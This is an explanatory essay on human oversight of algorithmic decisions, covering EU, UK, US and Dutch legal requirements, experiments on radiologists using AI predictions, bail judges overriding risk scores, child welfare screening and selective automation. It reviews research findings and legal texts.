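Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems, applies to the system as a whole more than to each decision. Companies that supply high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. The organisation using the system must assign this work to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

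Oversight under Article 14 involves seeing the output, since nobody can interpret or override an answer they haven't seen. Overseers can disregard the output in a particular case, but nothing requires them to judge the case before seeing the output. The timing is also loose, because "while in use" covers both an officer who considers every refusal before it goes out and a supervisor who watches a dashboard and reverses a refusal the next day. A lender with such a supervisor might satisfy Article 14 even if all its refusals still counted as solely automated under the GDPR.

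When a system identifies people from a distance by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to verify and confirm a match independently of each other before anyone acts on it. Both may still start from the machine's match. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is deemed disproportionate.

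These duties were due to start for credit scoring on 2 August 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. The timetable in the IAPP's *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, slides from an association of privacy professionals, had the amended Act in force on 1 August, the day before the duties were due to start. If that timetable held, the porter's lender does not yet have to comply with Article 14.

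### California and Colorado

Colorado's AI law, as legislators passed it in 2024, provides for human involvement after the decision. Someone who receives an adverse decision about a matter such as a loan or a job can appeal, and the appeal must allow for human review if technically feasible. An exception applies where the delay could endanger someone's life or safety. The law does not address whether the reviewer should see the AI system's output. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they debated changes, so the 2024 wording is a better guide to the law's approach than to a lender's current obligations.

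California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in rules that took effect in January 2026. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

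This is the only one of these definitions that expressly requires the person to use the output. It doesn't specify when the person must be involved, though someone who can "make or change" a decision presumably has to be involved before the business carries it out.

| Text | Does the person use the output? | When does the person come in? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not specified | Before the decision, to avoid the ban; afterwards, as a safeguard |
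| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Not specified | In the taking of the decision |
| ICO draft guidance | Allowed; must also consider the data behind the decision | Before the organisation applies the decision |
| Dutch consultation | Allowed; suggests some decisions without it | Before the final decision, preferably before the algorithm has settled it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Expected, with freedom to disregard it | While the system is in use; before any action for biometric matches |
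| California's rules | Required | Not specified |
| Colorado's 2024 law | Not specified | On appeal |

None of these texts forbids the person to see the model's output, and some would make it risky for a lender to hide it. Suppose an officer rates every file without seeing the score, and a formula then averages the officer's rating with the model's. The porter gets an independent human judgment that counts for half of the result. But nobody analyses the output or has the authority to change the final answer, so on a literal reading of California's rules, the arrangement has no human involvement. It would probably fail the ICO's criteria too. A lender takes less legal risk if it shows its officer the "22%" from the start, provided that the officer reads the file and is free to disagree.

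## Do experts judge better with the algorithm's answer or without it?

Showing the porter's officer the "22%" may be legally safer, but it helps the porter only if the officer decides better with the number than without it. This is hard to test in lending, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Medical researchers can get closer to an answer by giving many doctors the same patient's X-ray, with and without an AI's prediction, and comparing each reading with a specialist panel's opinion.

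Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested this question with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The main result is the same in the first version, from 2023, and the August 2026 version.

### Four versions of a patient's file

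The researchers showed radiologists a patient's chest X-ray either alone or with the AI's predictions, the clinical history, or both. The clinical history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays, which gives a probability for each of a list of findings. It doesn't use the clinical history, so only the radiologists could take that into account.

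Radiologists differ widely in skill, so the researchers compared each one's readings across conditions. Most of the radiologists (159) read different cases under each condition. Another 33 read the same sixty cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier answer. The remaining 35 read fifty cases without the AI and then again with it.

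To establish the right answers, the researchers had five chest specialists at Mount Sinai estimate the probability of each finding from the patient's X-ray and history. They counted a finding as present if the average estimate was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this study means agreement with the specialists. The researchers had little choice, because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order the existing tests selectively. But if all five specialists made the same mistake, a radiologist who got the case right would be marked wrong. The results held up under several other standards, including one that excluded cases where the specialists' average was close to 50%.

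The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined a radiologist's unaided reading with the AI's prediction would have beaten 86%, so using both could have improved accuracy. When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their own probability estimates moved about 18% closer to them. But their average accuracy on the two main findings did not improve significantly, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Readings with the AI also took about 4% longer.

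The radiologists' accuracy was similar to that of the radiologists who had originally read these X-rays at Stanford, and paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference. This suggests that they tried about as hard as they would with real patients. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data for all fifteen findings that the AI predicted, scoring each reading as right or wrong. Accuracy still rose only slightly, from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it.

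### When assistance helped and when it harmed

AI assistance had two opposite effects that cancel out in the average. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction became more accurate when the predicted probability of a finding was close to zero, and less accurate when it was in the middle of the range. Assistance also helped on cases where the radiologist had been unsure without it, but did harm where the radiologist had already been confident that nothing was there. On average, 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

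The harm from vague predictions is surprising because a Bayesian reasoner, who updates beliefs by the rules of probability and correctly understands how the evidence arises, can't expect to do worse with more information. Such a reasoner gives worthless information no weight. The radiologists did worse over a whole range of predictions, so they must have been combining the evidence incorrectly.

Agarwal and colleagues describe how people combine evidence with a formula:

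log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(odds on the person's own evidence)

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is when the finding is present than when it is absent. For a perfect reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the likelihood ratio accounts for what the person already knows. Automation neglect means *b* is smaller than *d*, and automation bias means *b* is larger than *d*.

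Automation neglect, or giving an AI's prediction too little weight, does not by itself make assistance harmful, at least if people weigh their own evidence correctly. Someone who underweights the prediction adjusts their judgment in the right direction but not far enough. If the prediction changes their decision, it would have changed a perfect reasoner's decision too. They miss some of the benefit but still do better than they would without the AI.

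Correlation neglect, or treating related evidence as if it were independent, can do real damage. The radiologist and the AI work from the same X-ray, so when they agree, both may be relying on the same shadow. Agarwal and colleagues call the general form of this error "signal dependence neglect".

### The same shadow, counted twice

Suppose 10 in 100 patients have a certain condition, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the condition as in those without it. The odds become 4 to 9, which is a probability of 31%. The AI's prediction also has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the prediction rests on separate evidence, the radiologist should multiply again, and the odds become 16 to 9, or 64%. But if it rests entirely on the same shadow, it adds nothing, and the probability stays at 31%. A doctor who treats anyone more likely than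 not to have the condition would treat this patient at 64% but not at 31%.

Automation neglect reduces the error from double-counting but doesn't remove it. If the radiologist gives the AI's prediction a quarter of its proper weight, its likelihood ratio of 4 shrinks to about 1.4 and the radiologist's estimate is 39%. Agarwal and colleagues estimated from the radiologists' own recommendations that they considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed finding. By that weighting, a doctor should follow up any case with a probability above one in three. The radiologist would therefore follow up this case, even though the correct probability of 31% is below the threshold.

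Correlation neglect can move people in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a 30% probability for a finding that 10% of patients have. On its own, that is a reason to suspect the finding. But a radiologist who has noticed a marked shadow would expect an AI looking at the same image to give a much higher figure, so 30% should make the radiologist less suspicious. The participants seem to have missed this. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their average probability, although correct reasoning would have lowered it. In 22.5% of the readings, ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and the radiologist's would change the estimate in the opposite direction from the correct revision, and in those readings the AI made participants less accurate.

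The version of the formula that fitted best combined both errors, with *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. A version with automation neglect alone wrongly predicted that assistance would help across the whole range. Agarwal and colleagues also considered whether radiologists might revise their probabilities only upwards, perhaps because they fear being sued over a missed finding. But when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, radiologists revised downwards and improved.

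The formula may be wrong. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 US residents to judge whether people in photographs were over 21, then showed them an AI's recommendation and let them revise. Participants revised their judgments most when the AI contradicted one they were nearly certain of, and hardly at all when it confirmed one. The formula predicts smaller revisions from people who are nearly certain than from people who are unsure, and two other rules predicted the revisions better. These participants were not experts, and the AI gave them a yes-or-no answer rather than a probability, so radiologists may behave differently. Agarwal and colleagues' advice about who should decide does not depend on the formula, because they derived it directly from the measured performance of the radiologists and the AI.

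### Next to the AI, not with it

Under that advice, each case goes to the radiologist alone, the AI alone, or the radiologist with the AI's prediction, depending on what the AI predicts. A radiologist costs about $10 per patient, and the researchers treated the AI as free. They varied the cost of missing a finding and reported results mainly for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung.

If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. Radiologists should take part in more cases as that cost rises, but even at very high costs they take part in only 51%, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. Seeing the prediction improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that the finding was absent, but the AI alone was more accurate still. When the AI was uncertain, the radiologists did better without it. An assisted decision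 was therefore rarely the best choice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mainly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

The best division of cases would be more accurate than sending every case to an unaided radiologist, and would save about $4.90 of a radiologist's time per case. If radiologists made no mistakes in reasoning, the best division would send far more cases to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend separating people from the AI "unless these mistakes can be corrected".

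The calculation covers one finding at a time, but a patient may have several. It also assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment. If a hospital sent them only the cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain, they might work out how the cases were chosen and read them differently. CheXpert gives only probabilities, so the researchers leave open whether the same advice would apply to generative AI, which can also provide explanations and answer questions.

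### When the AI overtakes an assisted person

Improving an AI does not necessarily make it a better assistant. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the available evidence as a pool of cues, some held only by the person, some only by the AI, and some by both. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has.

Two opinions can be far more informative than one when they rely on evidence that overlaps little. In one example, a disease affects 1 in 1,000 people, and the doctor and the AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A positive result from either one, considered alone, means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If both are positive and they used separate evidence, the chance is 83.1%.

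Amin and colleagues then consider a person who treats overlapping evidence as separate. They measure the strength of evidence by its precision, the inverse of its variance. Let *τ₀* be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *τ_H* that of the person's evidence, *τ_A* that of the AI's, and *T* the sum of all three. With the AI's help, the person's expected squared error is 1/*T* + 2*λτ_A*/*T*². The first term is the error if the evidence were separate, and the second is the error added by the overlap.

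Suppose that *τ₀* and *τ_H* are both 1 and that the person already has two thirds of the AI's cues. The formulas then give these errors:

| Precision of the AI's evidence | Person alone | Assisted person who double-counts | Assisted person who allows for overlap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

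The weak AI makes the double-counting person slightly worse. The AI that matches the person helps, and the team beats both of its members. A slightly stronger AI improves the assisted person's judgment further, but in this example the AI alone does better than the assisted person once its precision is about 1.1 times the person's. When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI helps. When it is above three quarters, the double-counting person is never the best choice, however strong or weak the AI is, although the three-quarters limit depends on the values chosen for *τ₀* and *τ_H*.

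Amin and colleagues conclude that AI alone will eventually outperform people who use it, if AI keeps improving and people go on using it in the same way. This assumes that the AI improves by collecting more cues from a fixed pool, that the person always has the same share of that pool, and that the person double-counts the cues they share with the AI. A person who allows for this overlap never does worse than the AI alone, and does better whenever they have a cue the AI lacks.

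Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, also consider automation neglect, the tendency to give an AI too little weight, and find that it can protect people. If someone ignores overlap and gives a weak AI full weight, the AI starts to do harm once more than half of its evidence overlaps with theirs. If they give it a quarter of that weight, it does harm only once the overlap exceeds 87.5%. But a strong AI starts to outperform people sooner if they underweight it.

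They tested their model on ChatBench, a set of experiments in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with one of two AI models from 2024. Workers gave the AI only a little over a quarter of the weight they should have. With the stronger model, GPT-4o, they got 85.1% right, while GPT-4o alone got 88.4%. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, they did about as well as the AI alone. The overlap between the workers' evidence and the AI's was small, at roughly 7% and 13%, and the workers did not ignore it completely. Trusting the AI too little was therefore a much bigger problem here than double-counting shared evidence. Radiologists and an AI reading the same X-ray probably share far more of their evidence.

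### Other experiments

Before these models appeared, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in decisions rather than tasks such as writing. The review *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) cites an example from this analysis in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, the person alone 55%, and the two together 69%. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to do quite a bit better.

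Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included the AI alone, and the experiments varied enormously. They checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed.

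The right comparison depends on what an organisation is allowed to do. If a hospital could let the AI decide alone, it should ask whether adding a doctor makes the result worse. If the law requires a doctor, the hospital should compare doctors who have the AI's help with doctors who don't. In that comparison, assistance usually helps.

Most clinical studies, but not all, find that experts judge better with the algorithm's answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians named the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with an AI assistant and 65% without. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies, in which clinicians with AI detected 79% of cancers instead of 66% and raised fewer false alarms, though the review describes the overall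 gain in accuracy as not statistically significant. In a trial of 50 clinicians described in *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning.

Some of the strongest evidence for assistance comes from people who could talk to the AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) also analysed ChatBench, but reached a more favourable conclusion than Kong and colleagues. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by 16. People improved even on questions the AI could not answer alone, so they were not just copying it.

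The two papers disagree partly because they score the AI alone differently. Riedl and Weidmann put GPT-4o's accuracy at 71%, and people working with it did better. Kong and colleagues kept only cases in which the AI had given a definite answer, and it was right in 88.4% of them. People may add most when the AI's answer is unclear and they have to ask it another question.

A radiologist with a list of probabilities can't ask a follow-up question, and neither can the porter's officer with a score. Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply. These people did better than people working alone only on questions the AI got right, and they did worse on every question it got wrong.

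Experts can also rely on an AI far too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The ten correct suggestions gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system, but not nearly enough to justify following it over what they could see on the mammogram. So the automation neglect in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment does not mean that radiologists generally underuse AI.

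### Correcting the errors

Agarwal and colleagues leave training to future research, but their participants had already received a lot of instruction. They read about the AI's performance, watched a video, looked at fifty example X-rays with its predictions, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start. They knew that the AI used only the X-ray, but still treated its predictions as separate evidence. Kovach and colleagues told about half of their participants how accurate the AI was and how often it gave each recommendation, and found the same patterns of revision in both groups.

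Training radiologists to trust the AI more could make their estimates less accurate unless it also taught them to account for the overlap. In the shadow example, a radiologist who gave the prediction its full weight but still ignored the overlap would move from 39% to 64%, further from the correct 31%.

Radiologists might also need to learn how reliable their own judgment is. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people underused AI more because they were overconfident in themselves than because they doubted the AI. Martin also found that, among radiologists with similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. The difference was about half a percentage point for each standard deviation, and it was not statistically significant in some smaller subsets of the data. This doesn't show that feedback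 on their own accuracy would help radiologists use AI, but it makes the idea worth testing.

People also need to adjust how much weight they give the algorithm in each case. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they know something it doesn't. An officer who has phoned the porter and heard about her father should rely on the score less than one who has only read the file. With constant weights, the call would count for too little, and the officer would rely too heavily on their own view when they had learned nothing new.

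Better weighting of the worker's and the AI's answers might not help much by itself. For cases in which the two disagreed, Kong and colleagues simulated it by choosing the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below the AI alone. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The real workers had read the AI's answer and could judge its reasoning, which helped more than better weighting.

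Amin and colleagues suggest changing the AI as well as the person. Developers could train it to predict what people miss, or design a display that separates its new evidence from what the person already has. A radiologist would then see that the AI's prediction was based on the same shadow they had noticed, and would not count it again. But this would first require knowing, or guessing, what that radiologist had already noticed.

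## What happens when officials and managers have the last word over a score?

Unlike people in an experiment, who have to look at every case, a hiring manager with hundreds of scored applications can skip most of them. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings on recruitment, suggests that this happens often. Most of the employers thought their tools only supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked the candidates for the next round by hand. But the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too much on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates at all.

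In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks each job candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. She was trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. Two applicants for the same job can therefore get different kinds of decision, one made by a person and the other in effect by a machine, and neither applicant can tell which kind they received.

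The manager also won't notice from her reading if the tool marks a strong candidate red, though she will probably notice if it marks a weak one green. Nobody else will catch the first mistake either, because the employer never sees that person work.

The ICO tells employers either to make human involvement real for every candidate or to treat the decisions as automated and provide the legal safeguards. In a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff that the ICO cites, 37% reported that their firms fully automated rejections. Candidates at these firms may be better placed than the red candidates in the case study, whose employer doesn't think it owes them any safeguards.

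### Judges and risk scores

Bail judges disagree with their scores much more openly. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States where an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant before trial. Judges can ignore the recommendation for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges went against 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

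A judge who overrides the algorithm may simply want to release more people than its designers did. To separate that preference from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked what would have happened if the 80 with the lowest scores had gone free. Some of those 80 were in jail, so nobody saw how they would have behaved. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

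On average, the judges' overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better to override it at random.

These records can't show what the judges would have done without a score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of a pretrial risk score, which compared decisions made with and without one in Dane County, Wisconsin. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and the judge got a printout only if the number was even. The printout gave three risk scores and recommended either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. It made little difference in the first 1,891 cases. The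 judge released the defendant on a signed promise in 705 of the 948 cases with a printout and 705 of the 943 without one.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used the same cases to test whether the printout made the judge more accurate. They considered two kinds of mistake: demanding cash from someone who would have caused no trouble without it, and accepting a signature from someone who then caused trouble. Nobody can observe the first kind directly. But because the cases were split at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would have caused no trouble. If the judge accepted signatures from a smaller share of these people in one group, more of them must have faced cash bail there. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in mistakes between the groups without knowing the total in either.

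With the printout, the judge agreed with the recommendation in about 75% of cases instead of 70%, but was not significantly more accurate. Following the recommendation every time would have been worse, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

The algorithm beat most judges in one place and lost to the judge in the other partly because the studies made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which tests only whether the algorithm or the judges rank defendants better. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as the judge received it, and it was harsher than the judge. A score can rank people well and still come with too strict a limit, as the porter's lender may have found with its 15%. The Wisconsin results are also interim and come from a single judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better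 Together?*.

### Overriding for another reason

An official may have a good reason to override an accurate prediction. In the early 2000s, Virginia gave judges a risk score meant to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff. Those who barely qualified for an alternative to prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so the score did influence judges. But fewer than half of the offenders whose scores qualified them for an alternative got one. Overall imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not fall, and the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

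Age explained much of this. Young people reoffend more, so they scored higher, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After judges began using the score, young defendants' chance of imprisonment rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Someone who thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance will see these overrides as good sentencing. That defence is weaker for the bail judges, because the law in their city let them consider only the risk of misconduct.

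Racial disparities did not measurably change across Virginia as a whole, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the score. This was partly because judges there used their discretion to be lenient more often with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same score.

Removing race or gender from a score may not help if the official already has a mistaken belief about a group. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) asked people to estimate test-takers' maths results, and showed them the average result of similar test-takers. When that average combined men and women, participants gave women lower estimates, although the women had done better. When participants saw separate averages for men and women, the gap disappeared. These were preliminary results from a laboratory task, but they suggest that the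 score alone isn't enough to judge whether an assisted decision is fair.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that lawmakers rely on human oversight as a safeguard even though people mostly lack the ability to provide it. Of the 41 laws and policy documents he examined, 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 require human discretion, and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement.

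Green says a nominal click is enough to get around many rules of the first type. Discretion does little good if people override the algorithm at the wrong times, and he cites evidence that they usually do. Rules on meaningful involvement require more of the reviewer, but explanations of the system can make people trust wrong answers more, and automation bias persists after training. Green also finds it perverse that an agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions.

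Green also objects that such rules make bad tools seem legitimate. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score which may not change any sentence has no use. That doesn't quite follow, since a score could leave Loomis's sentence unchanged and improve others. But he is right that the judge's discretion did not address the court's own concerns about COMPAS's accuracy.

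The person with the last word can also end up with the blame, like the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better, but holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible because they chose to put that system into use.

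### Child welfare screeners who resisted wrong scores

Green acknowledges one awkward piece of evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Some time after the county introduced the score in 2016, staff discovered that a fault had given the model wrong inputs, often zeros where there should have been a record, so workers had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

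Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even in the highest-risk cases, where they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. They could do this partly because the fault had not affected their own information. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they might have noticed a missing history.

The study is limited evidence for discretion. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the researchers judged workers' decisions against the corrected score, not what later happened to the child. So a worker who resisted a miscalculated score was not necessarily right about the family.

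Grimon and Mills measured what happened to 4,681 children in a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers could see a similar score for some families but not for others. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. On a combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment, the improvement was small and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046).

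Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions, but investigations shifted towards children who were more likely to come to harm, whatever their score. Grimon and Mills could not legally test the algorithm alone, but they estimate that it would probably have done worse than the teams that used it. This is the best field evidence that officials can improve on a score, and it is hard to reconcile with Green's claim that they almost never do.

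### What separates good overrides from poor ones

The good and bad bail judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Angelova and colleagues trace the difference in quality to information the algorithm did not use. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on details like an out-of-state address. Regulators can detect rubber-stamping by counting how often staff disagree with a system, as the Dutch authority suggests, but they can't use that count to tell good judges from bad ones.

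Knowing what the algorithm leaves out seems to help workers. In Colorado, they knew which inputs the score used. It summarised a family's past but did not include the new allegation, which a worker read aloud before the team looked at the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that, with the history already summarised, teams paid more attention to what had changed in the family.

Researchers often can't check what an official knew. In Dane County, they didn't have the police affidavits or know what lawyers had told the judge. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from another randomised trial of the same risk score, in Utah. Judges there decided from files, and the researchers obtained the documents the judges saw, which makes it possible to check whether an override had any basis in the file.

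The effect of time pressure is unclear. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes. The Colorado teams also had only minutes for each family, but they talked until everyone agreed, and one member could look up a record while another took notes. The hiring managers had no such routine, and nothing stopped them from skipping a file. None of these studies varied the workload at random, so we don't know how much of the difference between the groups it explains.

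Officials also have their own reasons to agree with a score. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that lenient recommendations in Kentucky raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that decisions there changed even though the predictions had not. Albright suggests that a judge who follows a lenient recommendation gets less of the blame if the decision goes wrong.

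Public scrutiny has the opposite effect, but it doesn't make judges more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Afterwards they returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct rates had barely changed. A loan officer has a similar incentive to refuse, because only the loans she grants can show up as losses.

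Officials also get poor feedback. A judge learns which released defendants offend but never which detained defendants would not have offended. The few cases judges do hear about can mislead them. After hearing that another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk people, with no detectable gain in safety.

Better records would help only up to a point. With about 600 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but they generally could not reliably tell which ones. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would have trouble identifying them.

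### Proof before use

Green would require agencies to prove that oversight works before they rely on it. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm, and Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. The agency would then test whether people can oversee the tool, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep tracking overrides.

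The Colorado results count against Green's pessimism but not against this remedy, since they are the kind of evidence he asks for. A harder problem is that the early tests might not predict much. Grimon and Mills doubt that online experiments carry over to complicated social services, and laboratory volunteers have no backlog or election to worry about. Green himself calls for monitoring because officials' use of scores can change over time, as it did in Virginia, where it declined.

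A trial in the office would be more informative and could be simple. Dane County assigned cases to groups by the last digit of the case number. The porter's lender could show its officers the score only on even-numbered applications, then compare the two groups using Ben-Michael and colleagues' method, which does not require knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid.

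## Which cases should be decided by a person and which by the machine?

The lender would learn from such a trial whether its officers do better with the score on average. But an average can hide one group of applications where officers only add mistakes and another where they prevent many. Selective automation means letting the machine decide some cases, usually those where its confidence is high, and sending the rest to people. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes how Facebook and other platforms moderate posts this way, with an algorithm filtering out those that are easy to recognise as inappropriate and human moderators screening the others. The results of the radiology experiment also supported dividing cases between the AI and people.

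### From declining to deferring

In 1957, Chow described classifiers that could abstain from answering. In the usual version, abstaining carries a fixed penalty. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for a mistake, the classifier answers only when its answer has an estimated chance of at least 90% of being right.

A fixed penalty for passing on a case ignores who will decide it next. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) imagine a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment and therefore passes possible ones to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, patients would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. Likewise, if a judge is biased against a group that is hard for the model to predict, it may be better for the model to decide anyway.

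Madras and colleagues' alternative, "learning to defer", trains the model to reduce the mistakes of the whole system, including those the person makes on the cases they receive. The older approach is a special case in which the person is equally likely to be wrong on every decision. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers because real decisions are hard to obtain and evaluate.

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point using medical examples. A hospital could give the doctor and the algorithm the cases each handles better, whereas researchers had been asking which was better at a task overall. To divide the cases this way, the hospital needs to estimate both the doctor's and the algorithm's chance of error on each one.

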